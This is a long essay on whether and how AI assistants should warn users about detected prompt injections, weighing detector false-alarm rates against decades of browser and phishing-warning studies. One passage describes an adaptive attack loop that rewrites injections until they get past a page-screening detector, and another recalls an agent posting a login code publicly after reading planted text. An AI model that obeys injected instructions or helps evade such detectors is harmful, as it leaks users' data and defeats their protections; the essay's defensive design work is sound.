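To build their benchmark, Chen and colleagues collected about 1.15 million suspicious-looking pages that a deployed browser agent had read. After removing duplicates, they had three models judge each page twice and kept it if at least four of the six votes were for an injection. Only 5.3% of the pages remained, a figure that is easy to mistake for the precision of a working product.

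The agent's detector flagged only about 603,000 of the pages, so its precision can't be calculated from that figure alone. Most of the other pages came from a sample that matched simple text patterns, and the researchers don't report how many pages from each group passed the vote. The vote was also deliberately strict and may have rejected some real injections. Still, even if the detector had flagged every page that passed, only about a tenth of its flags would have passed the vote.

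### How many false notices one person would see

How many notices a person sees depends mainly on the false alarm rate and how much the assistant reads. Suppose it reads 200 items a day for someone who uses it for both email and browsing. A false alarm rate of 1.35% would then produce 2.7 false notices a day. Claude Opus 5.5's rate on HTML would produce about eight, and GPT-6 Astra's about 29.

To keep false notices to one a month, the detector could wrongly flag only 1 in 6,000 harmless items, about one-eightieth of the 1.35% rate. At the rate measured for web pages, this person's assistant would encounter an injection about once every 20 months, so the user would still see around 20 false notices for each correct one.

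Summaries make the problem worse because they combine many items. If each harmless email has a 1.35% chance of triggering the detector, independently of the others, about a third of 30-email summaries will contain at least one false alarm. Gemini would show the message "some content was excluded" with each of those summaries. Google does not appear to have published a false alarm rate for Gemini's detector. The rate for email is presumably well below 1.35%, since otherwise users would see the banner daily.

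Individual users may be far from these averages, because the text most likely to trigger a false alarm is text about prompt injection. Nakibly and Babo also tried a plain keyword search, and 116 of its 123 matches were wrong. Many of the wrong matches were security discussions, vulnerability reports or tests of detectors. Google also found that most matches in a simple web search were harmless, and many were in research papers and articles on the subject. A security engineer might therefore see the banner every day, while someone who rarely reads about security might hardly ever see it.

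A false alarm also harms the user when the product removes the flagged item. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, BrowseSafe-Guard checked each page before an agent could read it. It blocked 6.9% of the clean pages, and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 97.9% to 91.2%. In an email summary, a false alarm could leave out a harmless message, and the user could miss a deadline.

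### Which browser warnings the banner resembles

Phishing and malware warnings, which relied on a list of known harmful sites, were almost never wrong in 2013, whereas mistakes by site owners often set off certificate warnings. At published error rates, a banner about injected instructions would also often be a false alarm, because the detector looks for wording that both attackers and harmless writers use. OpenAI's dialog about unverified links can likewise appear when a link is harmless.

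A list of known attacks would be more accurate, and it might not need to be long. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections they collected. But a list of phrases also matches every article that quotes them, and an attacker can easily reword an instruction. A list of confirmed malicious pages or senders wouldn't flag an article for quoting an attack, but it would miss an email written for a single victim.

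Gemini's notices use the same wording for links on the Safe Browsing list and for injected instructions that Google's detector flags. If the detector is often wrong, users may learn to doubt the banner even when it warns about a link that Google knows to be dangerous.

At first, though, many users will probably believe a false banner. *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong* (Horne and Nevo, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,313 participants, which found that people relied on warning labels when deciding whether to trust news, even when the labels were mistaken. Horne and Nevo attribute this to people's experience with human-written labels, which are mostly correct. Users would have a different experience with a banner that is usually wrong, but until they noticed its errors, they might distrust a genuine email or its sender for no reason.

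### Attackers who adjust

The 98% detection rate was measured on attacks that were not designed to get past BrowseSafe-Guard. Chen and colleagues therefore built BrowseSafe-Adapt, a system that rewrites each attack until it works, making up to 64 attempts. It places an injection on a page, runs an agent on an ordinary task and checks whether the attacker's goal was met. If not, one model analyzes why the attempt failed and another revises the text.

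The original injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of 1,024 tasks, depending on the agent. After revision, they succeeded on 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5, and 79% to 95% against the other five agents.

The researchers then repeated the test on one of those agents, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with BrowseSafe-Guard screening its pages. The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with original injections, but it mostly just delayed attacks that used revised ones. After eight attempts, attacks had succeeded on 60% of tasks with the detector and 79% without it. After 64 attempts, they had succeeded on 84% with it and 94% without it. In 848 of the 862 successful attacks, the detector had let the page through, so a banner that relied on it would not have appeared.

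Most real attackers would find this harder, because they can't watch the agent's response and try again 64 times on the same victim. They could, however, practice on their own copy of a widely available assistant. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) describes the same pattern in other defenses, which worked against fixed attacks but became much less effective once the attacks adapted. The software developer Simon Willison calls a filter that catches 99% of attacks "effectively worthless", since attackers will look for the remaining 1%. That standard is too harsh for a notice, which can still be useful if it exposes careless attackers. But his point is a good reason not to promise users a benchmark's detection rate.

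Attackers who adapt to the detector also lower its precision. If attackers in the worked example learned to evade it half the time, correct alerts would fall from 98 to 49 while false alerts stayed at 1,349, and precision would drop to 3.5%.

### What users infer when no banner appears

Once people know that an assistant warns about attacks, they may assume, with some reason, that an answer without a warning is safe. In the worked example, only two of the roughly 98,600 pages without an alert contain an attack, about 1 in 49,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the check. But if attackers adapted and the detector missed 90 of the 100 attacks, the risk on a page without an alert would be about 1 in 1,100, barely lower than before the check, and users would see no difference on the screen.

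Research on news labels offers the closest evidence on how people respond. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Implied Truth Effect* that a headline without a warning is ambiguous, because fact-checkers may have approved it or may never have looked at it. A reader who thinks approval is possible should trust the headline a little more. They show with a mathematical model that this follows from ordinary reasoning about probabilities, whatever the reader believed beforehand.

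They tested the idea on 5,271 Americans in the summer of 2017. Each person rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw no warnings, while the other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false ones. The warnings modestly lowered belief in the headlines that carried them and slightly raised belief in the rest, including the other six false ones. 1cademy's *The implied truth effect*, a set of reading notes on the paper, puts the increase at about a third of the decrease.

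If those proportions held generally, warnings would reduce overall belief in false headlines as long as more than a quarter of those headlines carried one. By the same reasoning, a detector that catches most attacks would do more good than harm, but one that attackers usually evade might not.

In a second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing, and the warning was a blunter label, "FALSE". The effect appeared again, and a substantial share of participants said they thought the unlabeled headlines had been verified. In a third group, some true headlines also had a "TRUE" label. This removed and even slightly reversed the effect, because readers could now tell that an unlabeled headline was unchecked.

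Other studies of news labels have had different results. *Enable people to identify science news based on retracted articles* (2023) reports that Yaqub and colleagues found no significant effect of credibility warnings on the sharing of true news. General warnings tell people to beware of false news without marking any particular story. In an experiment described in *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021), they made people more doubtful of true stories as well as false ones. An AI product's standing label is closer to a general warning, so it might make users more suspicious of everything, including harmless answers.

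The effect may be weaker for an AI banner than for headlines. Participants in Pennycook and colleagues' experiments saw labeled and unlabeled headlines in the same short session, which made the contrast obvious. Someone who has never seen Gemini's banner may not know that Gemini checks for attacks, and so would have no reason to feel reassured when no banner appears. The people most likely to be misled are those who have seen the banner a few times and concluded that it catches everything.

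"TRUE" labels worked as a remedy for headlines, but marking every summary that passed the check would be risky. A fact-checker applies the label after confirming the story, whereas a detector that finds nothing has not confirmed that an email is safe. Attacks that evade the detector would also get the mark.

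## Deciding whether to tell the user at all

When a detector flags an email, the product can leave it out of the answer without telling the user, leave it out and tell the user, or ask the user whether to continue. Gemini removes some or all of the flagged material and shows a notice, Chrome's agent apparently ignores flagged content without showing a notice, and Claude in Chrome sometimes pauses for the user's approval.

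### The case for each choice

Removing injected instructions without telling the user takes none of their attention. It also avoids asking them to make a decision without the facts, since they usually can't see the injected text or check whether the detector was right. If the flagged text is a stranger's comment at the bottom of a web page, the user loses little when the assistant skips it and could do nothing useful with a warning.

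The main argument for telling the user is that a summary that omits a message is incomplete, and a user who doesn't know this will rely on it anyway. If a detector wrongly flags an email about a contract deadline and the product silently removes it, the user gets the same kind of misleading summary that attackers in the public competition tried to produce.

A false browser warning only wastes the user's time, but a notice about a wrongly removed email lets the user go and read it. At the error rates published so far, most flagged items would be harmless. That is a good reason to tell users that an email is missing without calling it an attack. Google asks users to send feedback if they think Gemini made a mistake, but they can't report a wrongful removal unless they know that Gemini removed something.

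If the detector was right, the dangerous email is still in the inbox, and a notice that identifies it can keep the user from opening its attachment.

*Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2008), the technical standard for email, also discourages silence. It lets mail servers drop messages without notice but calls this "extremely dangerous", because people could lose confidence in email if servers did it too freely. Servers should consider it only when they have very high confidence that a message is seriously fraudulent or otherwise inappropriate. The parallel is imperfect because the email notice goes to the sender, and for hostile messages the default is to send none, whereas an AI product's notice goes to the recipient, who has a much better claim to know.

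Asking the user can help because the detector may be wrong and the user may know why. An engineer who asked a colleague for a report on prompt injection can guess that the flagged text is a quotation. Asking also lets the user restore a harmless email to the summary immediately.

### Blocking an advertisement or the whole page

In 2013, Chrome and Firefox used the same Safe Browsing list of dangerous sites but responded differently when a page on a trusted site loaded something, such as a script or advertisement, from a listed site. Firefox silently blocked that item and displayed the rest of the page. Chrome stopped loading the page and showed a full-page malware warning.

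Akhawe and Felt believed this difference explained why Chrome's weekly click-through rate for malware warnings ranged from 11.2% to 24.9%, while Firefox's stayed within one percentage point of its monthly average. In this situation, Firefox did not show users a warning about a trusted site, which they might have disbelieved.

That is an inference, since they did not test a version of Chrome that blocked such items silently. Their Chrome range also covered about nine months, compared with one month for Firefox. But *Your Reputation Precedes You* (Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, 2014) reported daily Chrome rates from 10% to 27% in October 2013 alone.

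They also described an incident that shows how disruptive Chrome's approach could be. On February 4, 2013, an advertising network was added to the malware list after attackers compromised its homepage. Chrome then showed warnings on sites that used the network, including the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. Among users who shared data with Google, the number of warnings rose from about 100,000 on a typical day to 1,254,520. The network called the warnings a false alarm, news outlets repeated the claim, and users bypassed 15% of the warnings. Five days later, a similar incident led to warnings on YouTube and other popular sites. News reports urged people to heed these warnings, and the bypass rate fell to 8%.

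Under Firefox's policy, readers would have seen the newspapers without the advertisements, and few would have minded. An assistant that can skip one suspicious comment and summarize the rest of a page could reasonably do the same. An email in an inbox summary is different, because the user asked for it and may need it.

### When the user knows the sender

Almuhimedi and colleagues tested whether people disbelieve malware warnings about familiar sites. They changed Chrome to record whether a user had visited the blocked site before, and collected 3,875,758 warnings over four weeks in early 2014. Users bypassed 25.4% of the warnings about sites in their browsing history, compared with 13.1% for sites new to them.

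This supports only part of Akhawe and Felt's explanation. If warnings about familiar sites caused the swings, the overall click-through rate should have been higher on days when more of the blocked sites were familiar, but Almuhimedi and colleagues found no such correlation. The daily rate for new sites stayed between 9.3% and 17.2%, while the rate for familiar sites ranged from 15.6% to 54.3%. Something else must have changed how people treated warnings about familiar sites from day to day, and the researchers suggested news coverage, word of mouth or the appeal of particular sites.

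They also surveyed people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, about screenshots of the warning. In the basic version, 37% said they would continue to YouTube despite the warning, but only 3% said so for an unknown blog. Across all versions, 34% thought an infected computer was the most likely result of continuing to YouTube, compared with 77% for the blog. Participants explained that YouTube was well known or that they had never had trouble there. Few seemed to realize that attackers can temporarily compromise a reputable site. The answers were hypothetical, so the difference between the two sites is more informative than the percentages themselves.

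Who had shared the link mattered much less. When a friend's Facebook post led to YouTube, 31% of participants said they would continue past the warning, compared with 27% when the link was on a disreputable song lyrics site, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some participants distrusted Facebook links because of spam, so a more trusted source might have had a larger effect.

Users will probably trust a flagged email that a colleague wrote, as people trusted YouTube, but they might be more cautious if the colleague only forwarded a stranger's document. Google advises Gemini users to be careful with content from people they don't know. That advice doesn't help here, because the planted text could be in a quoted message or an attachment that the colleague never read closely, or someone could have taken over the colleague's account.

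Users who trusted a familiar site over Chrome's malware warning were usually mistaken, because the warning was nearly always right. If an injection detector is usually wrong, a user who trusts a colleague's email over its warning will usually be correct. Asking the user is still not a good test for attacks, because a user who can't see the planted text has to judge mainly by the sender, and will say "go on" to a colleague's email whether or not it contains an attack. The product could check for itself whether the sender is a regular correspondent.

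Almuhimedi and colleagues recommended a separate warning for reputable sites, saying that the site is normally safe but temporarily compromised. An equivalent email warning would say that the message may contain text the colleague didn't write. Such a warning might not persuade everyone. Chrome's warning already said that a site could be dangerous even if the user had visited it safely before, and the researchers couldn't tell whether people had missed that sentence or didn't believe it.

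### Whether a notice is worth the user's time

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, gave an economic argument for saying less. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that people who ignore security advice are often making a rational choice. Everyone who follows the advice pays for it in effort, but only the few who would otherwise have become victims benefit. If the advice reduces the share of people harmed each year by Δp, and each victim loses H, it is worthwhile only if

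yearly cost per user < Δp × H

Herley applied this to phishing, using an estimate that 0.37% of users fell victim each year and assuming that each victim spent 10 hours recovering. That made the average loss about 2.2 minutes per user per year. Even advice that prevented every case would be worthwhile only if it took less than 0.36 seconds a day to follow. Checking web addresses for a minute a day would take 164 times as long as the average loss. Herley also found no evidence that a certificate error warning had ever saved anyone from harm, and concluded that practically all such warnings were false alarms.

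The same calculation works for a banner. Suppose a user spends five seconds on each notice. If the detector has the same error rate as BrowseSafe-Guard, from the web page benchmark, and injections are as common as those found on the open web, the user would see about 1,700 false notices for each correct one. Those would take more than two hours and twenty minutes of attention, so a correct notice would have to save the user at least that much on average. With only 20 false notices for each correct one, the total is less than two minutes.

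Removing the email has already prevented some of the harm, so the notice's benefit is only the further harm it prevents, such as by stopping the user from opening the attachment. But some false notices are also useful because they lead people to emails they would have missed, a benefit that Herley's formula leaves out.

Herley also observed in the same paper that phishing sites hardly ever used certificates, and thought attackers avoided them so as not to risk a warning. If so, the checks may be part of the reason for the lack of victims, and Herley accepted that the false alarms were no reason to abandon certificates. This reply to Herley is a better argument for the detector than for the banner, since removing planted text could discourage attackers whether or not anyone tells the user.

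Akhawe and Felt quoted Herley as an example of the belief that users are oblivious to security, but found that most users heeded malware and phishing warnings. Their data are still broadly compatible with Herley's economic argument, because users of both browsers they studied most often bypassed certificate warnings, which are the most likely to be false alarms.

Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018) tested the theory with real money in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities*. They recruited 150 people online and gave them simulated bank accounts with up to $5 that they could keep. Each participant learned that their risk of losing the money to a simulated hack was 1%, 20% or 50%. Participants could reduce this risk by entering a code from a text message each time they logged in. The researchers then compared the money each choice could save with the value of the time it took.

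In a study by Redmiles and colleagues, slightly more than half of participants made the choice that was best for them financially. People at higher risk used the protection more often and chose better. At medium risk, 58% chose well in the first round and 69% in the second. People at the lowest risk did much worse, which is discouraging for AI notices, since attacks on any one person are rare. Users of AI assistants also don't know the odds, which the researchers told their participants.

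Redmiles and colleagues estimated that urging everyone to adopt the protection could cost more than it saved, while urging only people with higher risks or lower costs could be worthwhile. Herley also favored directing advice at the people most at risk. An AI product might therefore report more detections to a finance department than to private users. Herley's estimates of harm were also low partly because banks refund most stolen money, but a refund can't undo the leak when an assistant sends a confidential contract to a stranger.

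### Errors that users cannot bypass

In Akhawe and Felt's data, 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings offered no bypass, such as those for PayPal and Twitter, compared with only 1% of Firefox's.

*HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS)* (Hodges and colleagues, 2012) is a standard that lets any website ask browsers to end the connection, without offering the user a way to proceed, if they have any problem making it secure. Hodges and colleagues call the usual option to click through "a recipe for a man-in-the-middle attack", in which someone intercepts the connection.

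The rule is easier to justify because the website's owner has agreed to it, can keep the certificate valid, and accepts that a mistake will lock visitors out. People who send emails have no such agreement with the maker of an AI assistant, although an employer could choose strict blocking for its own staff. Hodges and colleagues also warn that an attacker who gets the policy applied to a site without encryption can make that site unusable. Similarly, anyone who can edit a shared document might be able to make an assistant refuse to read it.

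Google decided not to block malware sites completely, even though its warnings were rarely wrong. Almuhimedi and colleagues explain that a determined user might turn off Safe Browsing and lose its protection in the future, or open the site in another browser that didn't block it. Chrome even had a hidden override for errors that users supposedly couldn't bypass, as Helme complained in *Bypassing HSTS or HPKP in Chrome is a badidea*.

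A user whose assistant refuses to summarize an email can get around the block too. Reading the original is often safer than giving it to another assistant with a weaker detector, because the planted text is meant for the assistant, although links and attachments may still be dangerous. If the product says which email it left out and lets the user open it, fewer people will have a reason to try another assistant.

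### A rule for choosing

Whether to tell the user depends on how precise the detector is in the actual product (not on a benchmark), how much harm a mistake would do, and whether the user can do anything useful.

If the user can do nothing useful and wouldn't miss the content, the product should remove it silently and keep a record for security staff. If the user asked for the content or can still open it elsewhere, the product should tell them that the content is missing. When confidence is high, the notice can also warn that the content is dangerous.

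The product should ask the user only if they know something the system doesn't and a wrong answer would do limited harm. If a wrong answer could do serious harm, the product should block the action and explain why.

| Situation | Confidence | Harm from a mistake | What the user can do | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's comment on a web page contains suspicious text | Low or high | Small if the comment was harmless | Nothing useful | Remove it silently and keep a record |
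| An email matches a known attack | High | Large if the email gets through | Report it and avoid its attachment | Remove it and identify the dangerous email |
| A colleague's email looks slightly suspicious | Low | A missed deadline, or a false summary | Read the original | Leave it out and say so, without calling it an attack |
| The assistant is about to give a shop the user's address | Low | Limited | Say whether they meant to share it | Ask |
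| The assistant is about to send confidential files to an unknown address after reading suspicious text | Low or high | Severe if the action goes through | Check the request and send the files themselves | Block the action and explain |

A detector with a high false alarm rate can make this rule unworkable, because many summaries will leave out a harmless message. Telling users every time would soon tire them, and saying nothing would leave them with unreliable summaries. The team should raise the detector's threshold for flagging messages before deciding whether to tell users, even if it then misses more attacks.

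## Choosing between a passive banner and an interruption

A product team that decides to tell users about a detected attack must also decide how strongly to interrupt them. A passive banner takes only a glance to read but is easy to overlook. A dialog that blocks the answer is hard to miss, but every false alarm stops someone's work. Browser makers faced the same choice in the 2000s and moved toward interruption, partly because studies showed that people missed or explained away weaker warnings.

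### From toolbars to full-page warnings

Early browsers mostly relied on small signs at the edge of the window, such as a padlock icon for an encrypted connection. Whalen and Inkpen (2005), in *Gathering evidence*, used an eye tracker to see whether people looked at them. Participants often looked at the padlock, but hardly anyone clicked it for more information, and they stopped looking for security information once they had signed in to a site. Akhawe and Felt, summarizing the same study, add that none of the 16 participants looked at the padlock or the other signs of encryption when asked to browse normally. Participants presumably looked at the padlock mostly when they were thinking about security, which someone reading a summary of their email is usually not doing.

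At the time, several companies offered toolbars that displayed a warning or other information about the site the user was visiting. Wu, Miller and Garfinkel (2006) tested three of them. Their 30 participants played a personal assistant who shopped for an employer, following links the employer had emailed. Participants had to keep the boss happy without letting anyone steal his personal information, according to PC World's conference report *Anti-phishing toolbars efficient* (2006), whose title contradicts the study's result. Twenty of the 30 fell for at least one attack. The researchers had asked participants to pay attention to the toolbar, but many still didn't look at it. Others saw its warning and explained it away because the page looked legitimate.

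In a follow-up with ten people, Wu and colleagues used warnings that interrupted the task. None of the ten entered a password on a fake PayPal site, but four fell for an attack on a shopping wish list. Interruption seems to have helped most when people had money to lose, although ten participants are too few to be sure.

Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, compared the two kinds of warning in one experiment. They invited 60 people to what they called an online shopping study. Participants bought paper clips from Amazon and a cheap item from an electronics seller on eBay, using their own email accounts and credit cards. After each purchase, the experimenter sent a phishing email about the order and asked the participant to check their inbox. All but two participants clicked on at least one phishing link, and what happened after that depended on which warning they saw.

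| Warning | Participants | Entered details on a fake site |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2, interrupting | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer 7, interrupting | 20 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer 7, passive | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 |

The passive warning, a pop-up that appeared late and disappeared if the user typed anything, did no better than no warning. Six of the ten participants missed it at least once because they were looking at the keyboard or the form.

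That makes it a poor example of passive warnings in general. It also gave no advice and offered no choice, so some people who read it did not know what to do. A banner that appears with an AI answer and recommends an action could do better. The groups were also small, and the researchers assigned people to them by the browser they already used.

Interruption can't explain why Firefox's phishing warning worked so much better than Internet Explorer's, because both interrupted the user. Half of the Internet Explorer group said they had seen the warning before, compared with a fifth of the Firefox group. Internet Explorer used a similar page for certificate errors, and many participants mistook the phishing warning for a certificate warning and ignored it. Interrupting people makes them stop, but whether they then heed the warning depends on what they think it is.

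Still, an interruption can protect people who misunderstand it. Almost a third of the participants who heeded a warning believed the emails were genuine and that Amazon or eBay would now cancel their orders. They were safe anyway because they had left the site. A passive banner next to a harmful answer can't protect a confused reader in this way.

By 2013, full-page warnings had replaced passive signs as browser makers' main security tool, according to Akhawe and Felt. But even a full-page interruption does not always stop people. Most participants in Dhamija and colleagues' *Why Phishing Works* (2006) clicked through a pop-up certificate warning. In Sunshine and colleagues' 2009 laboratory study, participants bypassed Internet Explorer 7's full-page certificate warning as often as Firefox 2's small dialog. They bypassed Firefox 3's full-page warning, which took several clicks, much less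 often.

Internet Explorer 7 interrupted the user when a site was on Microsoft's list of confirmed phishing sites, and showed a passive warning when a site only looked suspicious. In Egelman and colleagues' experiment, the passive warning protected almost nobody. A detector for injected instructions can rarely confirm an attack, so an AI product that followed the same rule would show a passive banner almost every time.

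### Banners in email

Later research on email is more encouraging about banners. Petelka, Zou and Schaub (2019), in *Put Your Warning Where Your Link Is*, recruited 701 people on Mechanical Turk, supposedly to help find dead links in emails, and randomly assigned each person to one of seven groups. Everyone reported whether the links worked in the same ten emails, three of which contained a phishing link.

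One group saw a banner, modeled on Gmail's, at the top of each phishing email. Four groups saw a warning beside the suspicious link. The warning was either always visible or appeared when the pointer moved over the link. For two of these groups, the researchers also disabled the link in the email, so anyone who wanted to continue had to click the link's real address in the warning. Petelka and colleagues call this *forced attention*. The sixth group saw a full-page browser warning after clicking the link, and the seventh saw no warning.

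| Warning | Click-through rate for phishing links |
|---|---|
| None | 76.7% |
| Banner at the top of the email | 44.0% |
| Beside the link, always visible | 33.7% |
| Beside the link, on mouse-over | 30.4% |
| Beside the link, always visible, with forced attention | 15.6% |
| Full-page browser warning | 11.8% |
| Beside the link, on mouse-over, with forced attention | 8.7% |

The banner prevented many clicks, so passive warnings have some use. But moving the warning to the link lowered the click rate by another 10 to 14 percentage points, and disabling the original link lowered it by a further 18 to 22. Whether the warning was always visible or appeared on mouse-over made no significant difference.

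People who saw the banner hovered longer over the phishing links than people who saw a warning beside the link. Petelka and colleagues think the banner group had noticed the warning and were searching for what it referred to, but they often clicked the dangerous link anyway. This is a bad sign for Gemini's notice "Some content was excluded for security reasons", which doesn't identify the content. The experimental banner displayed the suspicious address, unlike Gmail's own banner, so ordinary banners may do worse than 44%.

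The full-page warning was probably less effective than the results suggest. Participants only had to find out whether a link worked, and a browser warning was a good enough answer, so they had little reason to click past it. Every warning was also correct. Participants found all the designs unobtrusive, with average intrusiveness scores of 1.5 or less out of 5, but they might have found them more intrusive after a week of false alarms.

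Many organizations add a tag such as "External" to every email from outside. In *Phishing Susceptibility and the (In-)Effectiveness of Common Anti-Phishing Interventions*, Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono (2025) tested such tags with simulated phishing emails in a large university hospital and found that they had either no effect or inconsistent effects.

More explicit warnings seem to have worked better. According to heise's *Study*, a news report on the hospital research, explicit warning banners and spam filters reduced risky behavior by up to 94%, while disabled links and browser warnings helped at least a little. The 94% is hard to interpret because a spam filter can protect people without anyone reading a warning, and "up to" describes only the best case. Still, the weak result for disabled links is a reason not to expect forced attention to work as well in a busy workplace as it did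 for Petelka and colleagues.

Some evidence supports external tags. In *Success Outcomes of Using External Sender Email Disclaimers*, a post to a mailing list for university security staff, Coller (2020) reported that clicks on targeted phishing fell by 41% after one organization introduced them. The organization had run phishing simulations for years and rolled the tags out gradually, so it could compare people with and without them. The method is reasonable, but a mailing-list post is much weaker evidence than a published field study.

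The two results may be compatible. An "External" tag is useful on an email that appears to be from the head of the reader's own department, because it shows that the email came from outside the organization. On an email that appears to be from a delivery company, the tag only confirms what the reader already assumed. A permanent notice on AI answers, such as "includes text from outside your organization", would probably have the same limitation.

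### Extra clicks, delays and disabled links

Designers often try to slow users down by adding steps between the warning and the dangerous option. Akhawe and Felt found that extra clicks made little difference, but a later paper from Google seems to contradict this, crediting such steps with an improvement of 2% to 15%.

Firefox's certificate warning in 2013 took three clicks to bypass. The first revealed a button, the second opened a dialog with details of the fault, and the third confirmed the exception. Akhawe and Felt found that 84% of users who made the first two clicks also made the third. They suggested that people make a single decision when they see a warning, based on the address, the message or how the page looks, and that further clicks rarely change it. They had no data on how many people stopped between the first click and the second.

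In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues showed some Chrome users a copy of Firefox's SSL warning without its final dialog for ten days in August 2013. Of the people who clicked "I Understand the Risks", 98% went on to click the button that this revealed.

The range of 2% to 15% in *Improving SSL Warnings*, by Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, repeats earlier findings. The paper cites the two earlier studies, and the numbers match the share of people who stopped at each step: 2% at the simple second click and about 15% at the dialog. It emphasizes this minority, whereas Akhawe and Felt had emphasized the large majority who continued.

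The percentages also make the effects sound larger than they are, because they cover only people who had already started to bypass the warning. Chrome users bypassed 56.1% of the copied Firefox warnings. If the final dialog had stopped 15% of them, the click-through rate would have fallen by about 8 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, the simple second click would have lowered it by only about one point.

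The dialog probably stopped more people because it gave them something new to consider, whereas the simple click only made them repeat a choice. Felt and colleagues concluded that the effect of an extra step may depend on its complexity. Neither figure includes people who saw no obvious way to continue and left without clicking anything. A hidden button might lead quite a few people to leave this way, because it takes effort to find and suggests that the browser maker advises against using it.

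In an AI product, a second "Are you sure?" after "Continue" would annoy users and stop almost none of them. Forced attention was far more effective in the 2019 email experiment. It changed what people had to click on, so that they could hardly avoid seeing the real address, and it cut the click-through rate by more than half without adding a click.

Petelka, Berens and colleagues compared forced attention with a short delay in a larger experiment, *Restricting the Link* (2025). They gave 1,320 people 15 emails, including three with phishing links. Some participants couldn't click a flagged link for the first two to five seconds, some had to click the address in the warning, and others had both restrictions or neither.

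People who saw no warning clicked 87.5% of the phishing links, and those who saw one clicked an average of 43.9%. Among people who saw a warning, the click rate was 38.5% with forced attention and 49.2% without it. The rate was 42.2% with a delay and 50.5% without one. The main test found no difference between delays of two, three, four and five seconds, so a team that wants a delay has little reason to make it long.

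These effects are much smaller than in 2019. One possible reason is that the new warning, "This link might be dangerous!", was more tentative than the earlier "Fake Website, Don't Click!" The artificial setting probably mattered too. In the 2025 experiment, 59% of participants said they had clicked on links because they felt safe doing so in a research study, and the researchers think click rates would be lower in people's own inboxes.

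The researchers also put the warning on one harmless email. With forced attention, participants clicked the wrongly flagged link 32.8% of the time, slightly less often than they clicked the phishing links. They evidently weren't using the displayed address to tell good links from bad ones, and most were just obeying the warning. The comparison is a little imperfect because the harmless email always came near the end, after people had seen three correct warnings and become more cautious. Still, it suggests that a stronger interruption makes people more likely to obey a warning but no better at judging whether it is right. If most of a detector's alarms are false, such an interruption will mostly keep people away from harmless content.

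An interruption can also require the user to think. *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025) describes one in which, before a link opens, the user has to solve a small puzzle about its address, for example by choosing from a list. The user's answer depends on where they think the link leads. Someone who sees a familiar company's name in the address and wrongly assumes that the company owns the site will give the wrong answer, which triggers a warning. The paper points out that the puzzle also checks whether the destination is the one the user intended.

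Before it sends a file, an AI assistant could ask the user to pick the intended recipient from a list. A user who never meant to send anything would notice at once, but might press "Continue" out of habit if the dialog only offered that button. Few people would put up with this more than occasionally, so it suits only rare and risky actions.

### Where to put the warning in an AI answer

Apart from one experiment with three kinds of AI warning, the evidence on where to place warnings comes from browsers and email, so advice about AI answers involves some guesswork. A team has three main options: a strip above the text, a mark beside a doubtful sentence or link, or a dialog that the user must answer before seeing any of the text.

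A passive banner disrupts the user least, and it works best when the product has already removed the dangerous content. Someone who overlooks Gemini's banner won't see any planted text but may not realize that the summary is incomplete, which is tolerable for most summaries.

The removed email may still be in the inbox with a malicious attachment, far from the banner in the assistant's window. Petelka and colleagues' results suggest putting a second warning on the email itself, as close as possible to the attachment. A company that runs both the assistant and the mailbox, as Google does with Gemini and Gmail, is well placed to do this.

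A strip above an answer that still contains the doubtful content is much more worrying. Wu and colleagues' participants explained away warnings because the page looked legitimate, and some of Egelman and colleagues' participants ignored the passive warning for the same reason. Egelman and colleagues therefore recommended altering the suspicious page or not displaying it. An AI summary looks at least as trustworthy as a well-made fake website, since it appears in the assistant's usual voice. The product should leave the doubtful part out and offer a button that opens the original message, so that only people who want the content have to take an extra step.

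The strip can also appear too late, because many assistants display an answer while still generating it. If the strip appears after the first few sentences, the user may already be reading or typing the next question, as Internet Explorer's users were when its pop-up appeared. The product can avoid this by finishing its check before it displays anything, though the user then has to wait briefly. The strip also needs markup that a screen reader can announce, because blind users often jump straight to the main text and miss a warning above it.

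A mark beside a particular item suits a danger that lies in one identifiable place, such as a link, a telephone number or a supplier's bank details. For a link, the product can apply forced attention by disabling the link in the answer and making the user click on the real address. Users who don't need the marked item are not interrupted.

Marking individual sentences is a poor choice for most other effects of injected instructions. The product would have to know which sentences the planted text had influenced, and a language model doesn't reliably distinguish between its sources. The damage may also be an omission, as in Gibney's invoice test, which leaves no sentence to mark. Readers might also trust the unmarked sentences more, as they did with unlabeled headlines. If the planted text could have affected the whole answer, the product should withhold the answer or generate it again without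 the flagged item.

Showing a dialog before the answer is the most disruptive option, because every false alarm stops the user. At published error rates, that could happen several times a day. The user would also have to decide before seeing the answer, with only the warning to go on. A dialog is rarely worthwhile for a summary, since the product can protect the user just as well by leaving out the flagged item.

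An interruption is justified when the user has to act quickly. Suppose the detector catches an attack only after the assistant has posted a login code on a public page, as Comet did in Chaikin and Sahib's demonstration. The user should change the password immediately but might not notice a passive banner for an hour, so a dialog should appear before any answer.

Interruption also makes sense before an action that only the user can confirm, such as giving a shop their home address. The dialog should show what the assistant will send and to whom, because a bare "Continue?" gives people no more to think about than Firefox's second click did. Closing the dialog should cancel the action, so that people who dismiss it without reading it get the safe result. Egelman and colleagues call this failing safely. When the product blocks an action outright, a passive banner is enough to explain what it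 blocked.

| Placement | Main cost | Hazard that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Strip above the answer | Many users will overlook it | The product has already removed the content or blocked the action |
| Mark beside a link or detail | The product must locate the danger, and readers may trust the rest too much | One identifiable link, number or account detail remains in the answer |
| Dialog before the answer | Every false alarm halts the user | An attack has succeeded and the user must act at once |
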